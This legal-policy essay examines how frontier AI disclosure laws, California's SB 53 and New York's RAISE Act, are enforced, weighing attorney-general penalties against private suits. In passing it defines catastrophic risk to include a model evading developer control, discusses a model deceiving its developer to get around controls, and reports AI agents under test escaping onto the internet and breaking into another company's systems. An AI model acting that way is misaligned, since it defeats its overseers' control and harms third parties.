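# Attorney-General-Only Enforcement versus Private Lawsuits in Frontier AI Disclosure Laws

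## Who can sue over a false or missing safety disclosure

Frontier AI disclosure laws are state laws that require developers of the most powerful AI models to tell the public how they manage their models' most serious risks. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and avoid misleading statements about safety. Only the state attorney general can seek penalties under these laws, and neither gives the public a right to sue over violations.

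The case for such laws starts from a shortage of information. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), written at the request of Governor Gavin Newsom, described "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry and recommended an approach of "trust but verify". Verifying is the harder part. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu et al., 2026) uses the term "enforcement gap" for the distance between what companies must disclose and the means of ensuring that the disclosures are accurate. The paper is about training data, which outsiders can do little to check by questioning a finished model, because its answers do not reveal whether people consented to the use of their data. Claims about safety tests run inside a company are probably no easier to check. Someone therefore needs the legal power to compel an answer, and the law determines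 who has it.

### Remedies and plaintiffs

If a developer publishes a framework promising to test every new model for its usefulness to someone building a biological weapon, then releases a model without the test, a court might order several remedies. A civil penalty is money that the developer pays to the state for breaking the law, whether or not the breach hurt anyone. Damages compensate a plaintiff for a proven loss, while statutory damages are a fixed sum per violation that a plaintiff can receive without proving a loss. Restitution is the return of money or property that the defendant took from the plaintiff, such as a subscription fee. An injunction is an order to do something or to stop doing it, such as an order to run the test or correct the statement.

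No single plaintiff can ask for all of these. In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyers unless a statute makes the loser pay, so which cases reach a court also depends heavily on who pays the lawyers.

| Who sues | What the plaintiff must prove | What the plaintiff can win | Who pays the lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | A breach of the statute; usually no victim | Civil penalties, injunctions, sometimes restitution for residents | The state, mostly through salaried staff |
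| Specialised agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission | A breach of the law that the agency enforces; for the Commission, typically a claim likely to mislead consumers on a point that matters to them | Orders to stop; penalties or refunds where the agency's statute allows them | Taxpayers |
| Local prosecutors, such as district and city attorneys | A breach of a law that names them as enforcers | Often the same remedies as the attorney general | The county or city |
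| Injured individual | A legal wrong, an injury and a link between them; often, reliance on the false statement | Damages or restitution, sometimes an injunction | The plaintiff, a lawyer working for a share of the winnings, or the loser under a fee-shifting statute |
| Class | The same, plus claims alike enough to try together | The same, added up across the members | Lawyers who advance the costs and take a court-approved fee |
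| Shareholders | A false statement important to investors, a culpable state of mind, a purchase or sale of the shares and a resulting loss | Damages for the loss on the shares | Usually as in a class action |

The shareholders' row reflects two 1970s Supreme Court decisions on the main federal ban on securities fraud. As Stephenson (2005) notes in *Public Regulation of Private Enforcement*, a survey of the legal literature, the Court required a guilty state of mind (scienter) and limited the private right to sue to people who had bought or sold securities. Someone who held the developer's shares throughout, or who only lives near the laboratory, cannot sue under the ban.

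A private right of action lets a person or organisation outside government sue over a violation of a statute. Federal courts once readily recognised such rights in statutes that did not mention them, but they no longer do. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that without evidence of Congress's intent, courts may not create a private claim, "no matter how desirable that might be as a policy matter". State courts apply their own versions of this test to state statutes. A plaintiff who cannot sue under a disclosure law can still look for another law that covers the same conduct. Consumer-protection and securities law are the obvious candidates because both cover false statements on any subject.

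### Standing

Even when a legislature lets people sue, a plaintiff may also need standing, meaning the kind of injury a court requires before it will hear a case. Federal courts derive this requirement from Article III of the Constitution. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not open the courts to people with only a general ideological interest in protecting the environment. *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) confirmed that a plaintiff in federal court needs a concrete harm even when a statute expressly grants a right to sue. A citizen alarmed by the untested model would therefore struggle in federal court, though a customer who paid for it because of the promise has a better chance.

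Penalties raise a further difficulty because the money goes to the government and doesn't compensate the plaintiff. In *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998), an environmental group sued a manufacturer that had failed to file reports on hazardous chemicals. The company had filed the overdue reports before the suit began, and the Court threw the case out. Two years later, in *Laidlaw*, the Court allowed a private suit for civil fines over a violation that was still going on when the plaintiffs filed. Stephenson thinks the reasoning of the two decisions is hard to reconcile, but concludes that in practice private plaintiffs can seek fines if the defendant has not cured the violation by the day of filing. Under that rule, a developer that had failed to publish a safety document could avoid fines in a private suit by posting it the day before the plaintiffs file.

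These rules apply in federal courts. State courts set their own, and some are more generous to plaintiffs. An attorney general who sues in state court for penalties under a state statute ordinarily does not need to show that anyone was injured. This is a large advantage when the statute is meant to prevent a catastrophe that has not happened.

### The three grounds of California's Unfair Competition Law

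California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, broadly bans bad business practices. It will come up often because so many AI companies are headquartered in the state. A plaintiff needs only one of the law's three grounds.

A practice is *unlawful* if it breaks another law. The plaintiff sues under the UCL over that violation, which lawyers call borrowing. A practice is *unfair* if it harms consumers and its justifications do not outweigh that harm, or if it offends a policy the legislature has declared. California courts have used both tests and have not fully settled on either. A practice is *fraudulent* if it is likely to deceive members of the public. Unlike ordinary fraud, this does not require an intent to deceive.

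Releasing the untested model could fit all three grounds, because the developer may have broken a disclosure statute, exposed people to a risk for no good reason and misled customers with its published promise. The attorney general and certain local prosecutors can seek civil penalties under the UCL. To sue, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice, and can win restitution and an injunction but no damages. Borrowing matters most for exclusive attorney-general enforcement, because a private plaintiff who could borrow a disclosure law would gain some of the private enforcement power that the legislature withheld.

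### Deterrence as arithmetic

Most of the scholarly argument about who should enforce a law goes back to a simple formula from the economics of crime:

expected sanction = probability of being caught and sued × amount

A law does not deter a company that cares only about money if the expected penalty is smaller than what the company gains by breaking the law.

Suppose the developer above would save $150,000 by skipping the test, the penalty is $1 million, and the violation has a 50% chance of becoming known. The attorney general, who has plenty of other work, sues over one in five known violations and always wins. The probability of paying the penalty is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the expected sanction is $100,000, which is less than the developer saves by skipping the test. Now suppose private plaintiffs can sue for the same sum and would do so over three in ten known violations, independently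 of the attorney general. The chance that nobody sues over a known violation falls from 0.8 to 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The probability of paying rises to 0.5 × 0.44 = 0.22 and the expected sanction to $220,000, which is more than the developer saves. The legislature could have reached the same expected sanction without private plaintiffs by raising the penalty to $2.2 million.

Landes and Posner's *The Private Enforcement of Law* (1974), published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* the following year, uses an economic model to argue against private enforcement. Catching violators takes investigators and lawyers, while a larger fine costs society little, so the cheapest system combines a high fine with a low chance of detection. If one violator in ten pays, for example, the fine has to be ten times the harm. A salaried public prosecutor can ignore the size of the fine, but a private enforcer who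 keeps it will spend money pursuing violators as long as doing so is profitable. Raising the fine therefore also raises the chance of detection, which leads to too much enforcement. The legislature can lower the fine to compensate, but in the model society is still worse off than under the best public system.

The theorem compares private enforcement with the *best* public system, in which an agency picks the ideal level of effort. It doesn't establish whether private enforcers are preferable to a real agency. It also assumes that the legislature can set the fine as high as the violator can pay. Where a statute caps the penalty well below that, only a higher probability of punishment can raise the expected sanction further, so extra plaintiffs seem more useful.

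### What private plaintiffs add

Farhang (2011), in *Litigation and Reform*, counted more than 1.6 million lawsuits enforcing federal laws over a decade, about 97 percent of them litigated by private parties. The total covers fields such as employment and civil rights, in which victims often know that something has happened to them, so it would be rash to expect as many lawsuits over AI companies' safety documents. But the figures do show how much of American law enforcement takes place outside government.

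Public enforcers have limited budgets, and scholars disagree about whether this means legislators wanted limited enforcement. The federal tax authority has long argued that another dollar spent on enforcement would bring in far more than a dollar. Landes and Posner think a legislature that refuses the money is sensibly preventing the over-enforcement that a profit-seeking collector would produce. Stephenson reports the opposing view that a small budget is poor evidence that legislators wanted little enforcement, because money is often scarce and cutting an agency's budget is a quieter way to weaken a law than refusing to pass it.

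Private plaintiffs also do not depend on an official's willingness to act. Stephenson cites research in which the Federal Trade Commission was less likely to bring antitrust actions against firms from the home districts of the members of Congress who oversaw it, and another study in which spending on lobbying by nuclear power companies made their regulator less likely to take enforcement action. Both concern federal agencies, and an elected attorney general faces different pressures, though hardly fewer. *Legislating for Litigation*, an article in the *California Law Review*, traces the growth of private rights of action since the late 1960s largely to Democratic Congresses that did not trust Republican presidents to enforce their statutes. Those Congresses added fee-shifting or multiple damages to make the suits worth bringing, so that the statutes could be enforced even if the executive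 branch did not act. A law that only the attorney general can enforce lacks this safeguard.

Another argument for private suits is that the people closest to a violation notice it sooner than a distant agency would. This argument seems weaker for AI safety than for, say, housing discrimination, because customers cannot see that a developer skipped a test. Shen and colleagues expect that complaints about false data disclosures may have to come from people who know the truth, such as data workers and vendors. For safety tests, the equivalent would be employees and outside evaluators. A private plaintiff can get the defendant's documents through discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence, but generally only after the complaint has survived a motion to dismiss, and the plaintiff already needs some facts to get that far. Attorneys general can often demand documents before they file a suit.

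### What private plaintiffs may cost

Private plaintiffs have little reason to consider whether a case is worthwhile for anyone else. Some file strike suits, which are weak claims that defendants settle because fighting them would cost more. In class actions, each member also has too little at stake to supervise the lawyer. Landes and Posner describe how the defendant can then agree to a generous legal fee in exchange for a settlement that is poor for the class.

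Legislatures also tend to write rules more broadly than they intend, because they cannot draft a rule that names every exception. A public enforcer can ignore trivial breaches, as police do with minor traffic offences in Landes and Posner's example. A plaintiff who stands to collect money for each breach will sue over the trivial ones too. Under a disclosure law, a trivial breach might be a framework that the developer posted two days late.

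The objection to private lawsuits that best fits AI disclosure laws is that firms that expect to be sued may stop helping regulators write standards. Stephenson describes how the nursing-home industry helped develop rules for itself, and plaintiffs then used violations of those rules as grounds for fraud suits. A developer writes the commitments in its own frontier AI framework, so the prospect of thousands of plaintiffs gives it an incentive to promise as little as the statute permits, in the vaguest words available. Attorney-general enforcement creates a weaker form of the same incentive, and its strength depends on how likely the attorney general is to sue. If the attorney general never sued, developers would be free to make bold promises without keeping them.

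### Public enforcers and the public interest

The argument for public enforcement assumes that the official chooses cases for the general good and answers to voters. There is reason to doubt that officials choose cases this way. Landes and Posner, who favour public enforcement over much of the law, concede that an official who can overlook violations can also enforce the law selectively, and they mention tax laws applied more harshly to opponents of the party in power. *State Public-Law Litigation in an Age of Polarization*, by Lemos and Young, describes how partisan the national litigation of state governments became under Presidents Obama and Trump. Republican-led states sued the federal government over health care and immigration policy, and Democratic-led states sued it over travel bans and environmental rollbacks. The same state officials decide whether to bring consumer-protection cases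 against companies, though those cases need not follow party lines.

Public enforcers, though salaried, also often seek large awards for self-interested reasons unrelated to deterrence, Margaret Lemos and Max Minzner argue in an abstract among the Harvard Law Review's *Legal Profession Articles*. Lemos had earlier written that when attorneys general sue on behalf of their citizens, the cases bear "a striking resemblance" to the class actions that critics complain about. If she is right, giving a case to the attorney general does not by itself remove the conflict of interest between lawyers and the people they represent.

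Burbank, Farhang and Kritzer (2013), in *Private Enforcement*, treat the choice between public and private enforcement as a matter of design, in which the strength of a private right to sue depends on plaintiffs' access to court and lawyers' incentives to take cases. A right to sue for a trivial sum, with no recovery of legal fees, may produce fewer cases than one determined public office.

Some statutes combine government and private enforcement. Under the federal False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the government, a private person with evidence gives a complaint to the Department of Justice, which has sixty days to decide whether to take over the case. If it declines, the private person can continue alone. Either way, if the suit succeeds, that person receives a substantial share of the recovery plus legal fees. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2000 even though the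 person suing need not have been injured, reasoning that the defrauded government had in effect assigned part of its own claim to that person.

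## California's SB 53

Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), requires developers to publish their own safety standards, follow them and not mislead anyone about them, but it sets no safety standard that a model has to meet.

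The act applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer counts as a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. When the act passed, the San Francisco Public Press, a local newsroom, counted five companies above both thresholds: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

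Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
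- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A chatbot that harms a single user falls outside the definition, however badly it behaves.

### What developers have to do

| Duty | Who owes it | Who faces a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
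| Publish a transparency report with each new model, giving basic facts such as its intended uses | All frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
| Add summaries of the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
| Send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
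| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days | All frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it | All frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about compliance with the framework | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers |

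The framework has to cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which the developer considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, and how it protects model weights (the trained parameters) from theft. The developer must describe its approach to each topic but chooses that approach itself, so what counts as a breach depends on how it words the framework. For example, a developer that skips a test on one model is in breach if it promised to run that test on every model, but probably not if it promised only to "consider appropriate testing".

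A large frontier developer can also change its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. A company that skipped a test could perhaps argue that it had already dropped the requirement and still had time to announce this. The act does not settle which version binds the company in the meantime.

SB 53 requires developers to report only four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them must already have caused harm: a catastrophic risk that has materialised, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. A company whose model weights are stolen does not have to report the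 theft if nobody has been hurt. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press that someone with full control of a stolen model could train its safeguards away.

The ban on misleading statements exempts a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances. If an executive sincerely announces that a model passed every test without having asked the people who ran the tests, the statement may be honest but is probably not reasonable, so the exemption probably wouldn't cover it. The attorney general therefore does not have to prove an intent to deceive, as shareholders must under the main federal ban on securities fraud. The statement must still be materially false or misleading, which leaves room to argue over vague or trivial claims.

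Outsiders will often struggle to check what developers publish, because developers may redact their documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original text for five years. The act does not expressly entitle the attorney general to see the originals, so the office would have to rely on its general investigative powers.

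### The penalty clause

Section 22757.15 of the Business and Professions Code provides the act's only penalty for breaking the disclosure rules. It applies when a large frontier developer makes a banned statement or fails to publish or send a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework. The amount depends on "the severity of the violation" and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The penalty must be recovered in a civil action "brought only by the Attorney General", so district attorneys, city attorneys and members of the public cannot seek it.

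The penalty clause leaves out smaller frontier developers. If a company with $400 million in revenue trains a frontier model and lies about its catastrophic risks, it breaks the law but faces no penalty under the act. The attorney general would need another statute, such as the UCL, to punish it. This gap seems to date from the last weeks of drafting. In July 2025, the bill's disclosure duties all fell on "large developers", so the penalty covered every developer that had those duties. The September amendments added a second group of developers with lighter duties and applied the penalty only to the first group.

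The act also does not define what counts as one violation, so a false sentence that appears in a framework and two transparency reports might count once or three times. It lists no factors for judging severity. Apart from the good-faith exception for statements, it does not distinguish deliberate breaches from accidental ones, and it gives developers no right to avoid a penalty by fixing the problem.

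The developer in the earlier example, which releases a model without the biological-weapons test it promised, has failed to comply with its framework and could face a penalty of up to $1 million. If its transparency report also claims that it ran the test, the attorney general could seek a second penalty for the false statement. The developer would have no incident to report, because an untested model is not a critical safety incident. The attorney general could not use the act to stop the release, because it provides for no injunction against a developer that breaks the disclosure rules. The state would again have to use the UCL or some other law to get a court order requiring the developer to run the test.

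The word "only" restricts who can seek this particular penalty. The act does not expressly forbid other claims over the same conduct, and one of its closing provisions states that its duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". Customers and shareholders therefore clearly keep whatever claims they already had. Whether the provision also lets private plaintiffs base a UCL claim on a violation of SB 53 is a separate question.

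Under section 22757.16, "the loss of value of equity" does not count as damage to property, but only "for the purposes of this chapter". This mainly affects the $1 billion threshold for catastrophic risk. A model's escape that cut a company's market value by $20 billion but did no other damage would not meet the threshold. The exclusion does not bar shareholders from suing for securities fraud, because those suits rely on a different law with its own rules on losses.

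SB 53 overrides local rules adopted since January 1, 2025 that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco, for example, could not pass its own version that residents could enforce. The act does not apply where federal law preempts it.

Enforcement also depends on what the attorney general learns. Incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, which may pass them to other agencies but does not have to. The reports and the summaries on internal use are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the office must publish anonymized, aggregate figures on incidents each year. A prospective private plaintiff would learn little from these figures, and the attorney general may depend on another agency to forward the best evidence.

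### The penalty in proportion

The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, or about seventeen and a half hours of sales. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, it is 0.002 percent, or about ten and a half minutes of sales. Ten maximum penalties would total 0.02 percent of the larger company's revenue. A single penalty would have to be $100 million to equal 0.2 percent.

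Deterrence depends on what a company gains by breaking the rule, and that gain also tends to grow with the company's size. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day. If skipping a test let it launch a model one day early, and the launch raised that day's revenue by just 1 percent, it would gain about $1.4 million. That exceeds the maximum penalty, even if the company were certain to be caught and sued. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the same head start would bring in under $14,000, so the penalty could deter a company near the threshold much more effectively.

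This calculation leaves out lost customers, worried investors and embarrassed executives, any of which might cost a company more than the penalty. Alexandra Tsalidis, a policy researcher at the Future of Life Institute, told the San Francisco Public Press that even a low fine matters because technology companies are "very transactional" and would have no reason to comply without one.

SB 53 penalizes a developer for failing to disclose, report or comply with a framework, so the newspaper misread the act when it divided $1 million by 50 victims and put the price of a mass-casualty event at $20,000 per life. A developer that did all three properly would owe nothing under SB 53 even if its model killed people. The victims' families would have to sue under other laws, which the act leaves in place.

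### How the enforcement terms changed

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after a much tougher bill of his, SB 1047, passed the legislature in 2024 and Newsom vetoed it. The two bills differed most in what the attorney general could ask a court to do.

| | SB 1047, 2024 | SB 53, committee draft of July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can seek penalties | The attorney general | Only the attorney general | Only the attorney general |
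| Highest penalty for a developer | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training; 30% for later violations | $10,000, $100,000 or $1 million, depending on knowledge and danger; $10 million for repeats of the worst kind | $1 million per violation |
| Other remedies for the state | Injunctions, damages, punitive damages, legal fees | None | None |
| Chance to fix a breach | None | 30 days for a first minor violation | None |
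| Independent audits | Yearly from 2026 | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Incident reports | To the attorney general within 72 hours | To the attorney general within 15 days | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days |

The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent their models from causing critical harms. Its large penalties would have applied only if a violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Because the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, the maximum penalty would have been at least about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The money would have gone into a special fund for the attorney general to enforce public rights. SB 53 has no such provision. The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis prepared for the Assembly's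 floor vote, estimated that enforcement staff would cost the state's general fund at least the low hundreds of thousands of dollars.

The attorney general's role in SB 1047 had changed during 2024. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* describes an early version that would have created a Frontier Model Division to advise the attorney general on possible violations. Another draft, the California Legislature's *CA SB1047*, also let the Labor Commissioner sue. In August, Wiener accepted changes that Anthropic had recommended. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, reported that these changes let the attorney general seek only an injunction, and only after a catastrophe. But the bill's text allowed an injunction for any violation, and penalties for an imminent threat as well as for actual harm.

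Newsom did not object to any of this in his veto message. He complained that the bill singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and he wrote that consequences for bad actors "must be clear and enforceable". Even so, Wiener dropped liability for harm from the next bill. He ended one of his posts announcing the July 2025 amendments with "No liability," according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

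Those amendments added the word "only". SB 1047 had provided that the attorney general "may" sue, without excluding other plaintiffs. I have found no recorded reason for the change.

In the letters that legislative staff reproduced in July and September, the two sides argue about penalties, deadlines and trade secrets, but nobody argues for or against private suits. Both sides seem to have assumed that the state would enforce the law. Wiener's "No liability" is the closest to a stated position on private suits.

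The July draft was in some ways stricter than the final act. In *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a July 16 hearing, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection argued that letting developers assess themselves was like letting students grade their own exams. Wiener agreed to require audits, but only starting in 2030 because few qualified auditors existed. He also agreed to scale penalties according to the developer's knowledge and the danger it created. The staff doubted that the attorney general could respond quickly to an emergency, so the amendments required developers to report imminent threats to a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

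By September the bill no longer required audits or let the attorney general redefine which developers it covered, and it directed incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services. According to a second analysis by the same committee, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), Wiener narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", but the analysis does not attribute individual changes to anyone. Wiener's spokesman told the San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had taken part in the discussions, that Anthropic had given technical help, and that Wiener had talked to TechNet, an industry group. Wiener's office declined to tell the newspaper who had requested which edits.

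The opponents' letters allow some educated guesses about why the bill changed. In July the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies asked that the ban on false statements cover only intentional, or at least reckless, ones. They got the good-faith exception, which is narrower because it does not protect careless statements. They objected to giving the attorney general power over the law's scope, and the final act instead has the Department of Technology make recommendations to the legislature. They also objected to defining contractors as employees in the whistleblower rules, and proposed a "covered person" category that would include both groups. The final act went further and left contractors out. The closest recorded reason for the move to the Office of Emergency Services is the committee's earlier doubt about the attorney general's speed. The worry about a shortage of auditors may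 explain the removal of the audits, though nobody has publicly claimed credit for it.

The industry had mixed success on penalties. The maximum fell from $10 million to $1 million, but the $10 million figure had applied only to a developer that knowingly created a serious danger for at least the second time. A first violation of that kind already carried a maximum of $1 million. The maximum for an accidental and harmless breach, such as a late report, rose from $10,000 to $1 million, and developers lost the 30-day period to fix it. The Chamber and its allies, who had twice asked for 60 days, complained of a $1 million fine "for a possible paperwork error". A court would have to consider the low severity of such a breach, so a penalty near the maximum is unlikely.

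Anthropic supported the final bill. It told legislators that without such a law, competition could push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. The Assembly passed the bill 57 to 7, and the Senate passed it 29 to 8.

### The lawsuit that employees can bring

SB 53 does let one group of private plaintiffs sue: "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Section 1107.1 of the Labor Code bars a frontier developer from preventing these employees from reporting certain concerns, or retaliating against them for doing so. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with the power to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that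 the developer has violated the act's disclosure rules.

SB 53's whistleblower provisions favour employees who sue. An employee must first show that their report more likely than not contributed to the retaliation. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can order temporary relief once there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, and it must consider whether the developer's conduct would deter other employees from speaking up. The order stays in effect during an appeal. An employee who wins can also recover legal fees.

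The section does not mention damages, and lawyers at Troutman Pepper Locke conclude in Regulatory Oversight (2025) that relief is limited to injunctions and legal fees. That may be right for claims under this section alone, but the act also preserves remedies under other state laws, including section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower statute. An employee who lost pay would have good reason to sue under both sections.

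The act protects covered employees who have reasonable cause for concern, even if they turn out to be wrong, and they can report a violation of the disclosure rules before any harm occurs. The San Francisco Public Press understated this protection in a later article, which reported that the act protects employees only if a safety problem has already hurt someone or they correctly predict a catastrophe. The newspaper is right that the act leaves out contractors and most of a developer's staff. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, another of the bill's sponsors, told the newspaper that companies had feared for their trade secrets and reputations if too many people qualified. Employees outside the covered group can still use section 1102.5 to report violations of law.

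Employee lawsuits help enforcement by protecting the people most likely to know that a company skipped a test, so that they can tell the attorney general. Only the attorney general can seek the $1 million penalty, and an employee's lawsuit cannot force a developer to publish a missing framework.

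## New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally much tougher than California's SB 53, but the final version is similar. It uses the same definitions of a frontier developer, a large frontier developer and a catastrophic risk, and it requires much the same framework and transparency reports. The two laws differ mainly in their penalties, their wording on private suits and New York's addition of a state office that supervises developers at the developers' expense. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so nobody has enforced it yet.

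### From the June 2025 bill to the March 2026 amendment

The New York Senate passed the RAISE Act almost unanimously on June 12, 2025, according to Andrews's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. That version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required disclosure and also barred a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries. The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The attorney general could also seek an injunction, so a court could have ordered a developer to keep a dangerous model off the market.

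The June bill would also have given the attorney general direct access to evidence. Developers would have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general and the state's emergency services within 72 hours, and to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. If the attorney general asked for the full safety protocol, developers could have redacted only what federal law required them to.

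New York governors often sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will pass agreed changes the following year, and Governor Kathy Hochul used this practice to reopen the whole text. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that her opening offer was nearly a word-for-word copy of SB 53. The sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, at first refused it. They eventually won back the 72-hour deadline, a duty to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each risk, and the new office. They lost the ban on releasing unsafe models and a size test based on computing costs, which would have covered companies that spend heavily but earn little. Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 and the amendment on March 27, 2026.

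The news service MLex covered the RAISE Act amendment under the headline *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026) because it added registration and reporting duties. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, emphasized that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent and narrowed the group of developers with the heaviest duties. These cuts matter more for enforcement than the added duties do.

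One change did help the attorney general. The June bill prohibited only *knowingly* false or misleading statements, whereas the final act adopts California's broader ban, including its good-faith exception, and so also covers careless falsehoods.

The amendment also reduced what developers have to report. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, AI agents whose hacking abilities OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into another company's systems. Under the June bill, a model acting on its own in a way that showed an increased risk of critical harm was a safety incident, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in. The final act uses California's definition of a critical safety incident. Under that definition, if nobody was hurt, OpenAI would have to report the break-in only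 if the agents had deceived it in the way the definition describes, and a lawyer could argue either way about whether they had.

### What the attorney general can ask for

The attorney general "may bring a civil action to recover a civil penalty" under section 1427 of the General Business Law, in the amending bill published by the New York State Senate (2026). The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each subsequent one. It covers the same kinds of breach as California's penalty. As in California, smaller frontier developers have duties but no matching penalty.

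New York's higher penalty for repeat violations could substantially raise the total in a large case. Ten violations would cost a developer at most $10 million in California. In New York the maximum would be $28 million if a court treated the last nine as subsequent violations, with $1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the others. The act does not settle whether a subsequent violation has to follow an earlier judgment or can be part of the same lawsuit. Under the June bill, the same ten violations could have cost $280 million. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, $28 million is only about 0.06 percent of a year's sales.

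The final RAISE Act no longer mentions injunctions, but an older statute, section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law, lets the attorney general sue over repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in the conduct of a business and seek an injunction, restitution and damages. A developer that kept violating the RAISE Act would presumably meet the illegality requirement. The attorney general could then seek an order to run a missing test, which the act itself doesn't provide for. This resembles borrowing under California's UCL, except that private plaintiffs cannot use section 63(12).

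### Does the act block private suits under other laws?

California's SB 53 lets "only" the attorney general seek its penalty and does not mention private rights of action. New York's act omits the word "only" but says that nothing in it "shall be construed to establish, authorize or create a private right of action" that is "associated with violations of this article". The June bill used just "establish". The two added verbs look like a lawyer's precaution and probably change little.

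The New York clause rules out an implied private right of action under the RAISE Act more firmly than California's clause does under SB 53. But it governs only how courts read the RAISE Act. A customer who sues over a false safety statement under a consumer-protection law gets the right to sue from that law. Like SB 53, the RAISE Act preserves remedies under existing law.

Another provision supports this narrow reading. The act preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for "any alleged harm, injury or damage" from a catastrophic risk or critical safety incident. This defence matters mainly when victims sue for damages, because the attorney general does not have to prove harm to obtain a penalty. Since the act itself gives victims no right to sue, the legislature must have expected them to sue under other laws.

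A defendant could still cite the broad phrase "associated with violations" to argue that a suit based entirely on a breach of the act is in effect a forbidden private action. New York case law gives courts a separate reason to agree. In *Schlessinger v. Valspar* (2013), customers who had bought furniture protection plans claimed that the terms violated a state maintenance-agreement statute that gave them no right to sue. They brought their claim under section 349 of the General Business Law, which bans deceptive business practices. The state's highest court held that a violation of the other statute was not enough, because the customers also had to show deception.

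So New York allows much less borrowing than the "unlawful" ground of California's UCL might. A developer that posts its framework two months late has broken the RAISE Act, but it hasn't necessarily deceived anyone, and a private plaintiff would have no obvious claim. If a developer falsely announces that its model passed a biological-weapons test, it may have deceived its customers whether or not the RAISE Act exists. The act could help those customers indirectly by making the developer publish the statement.

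Families of people killed in a catastrophe could sue for negligence and offer the developer's breach of its framework as evidence. But New York courts do not treat a breach of a company's internal rules as evidence of negligence where those rules demand more than ordinary care, and a developer could argue that its framework did. The plaintiffs would answer that, unlike ordinary internal rules, the framework is one a statute requires the developer to follow.

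### An office that developers pay for

The amendment created the Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust office (DIGIT) inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Its first full-time employee, the technology lawyer Marc Gilman, became deputy director in September 2026, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Newsday, 2026). The office opened its registration portal on November 10, as *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported.

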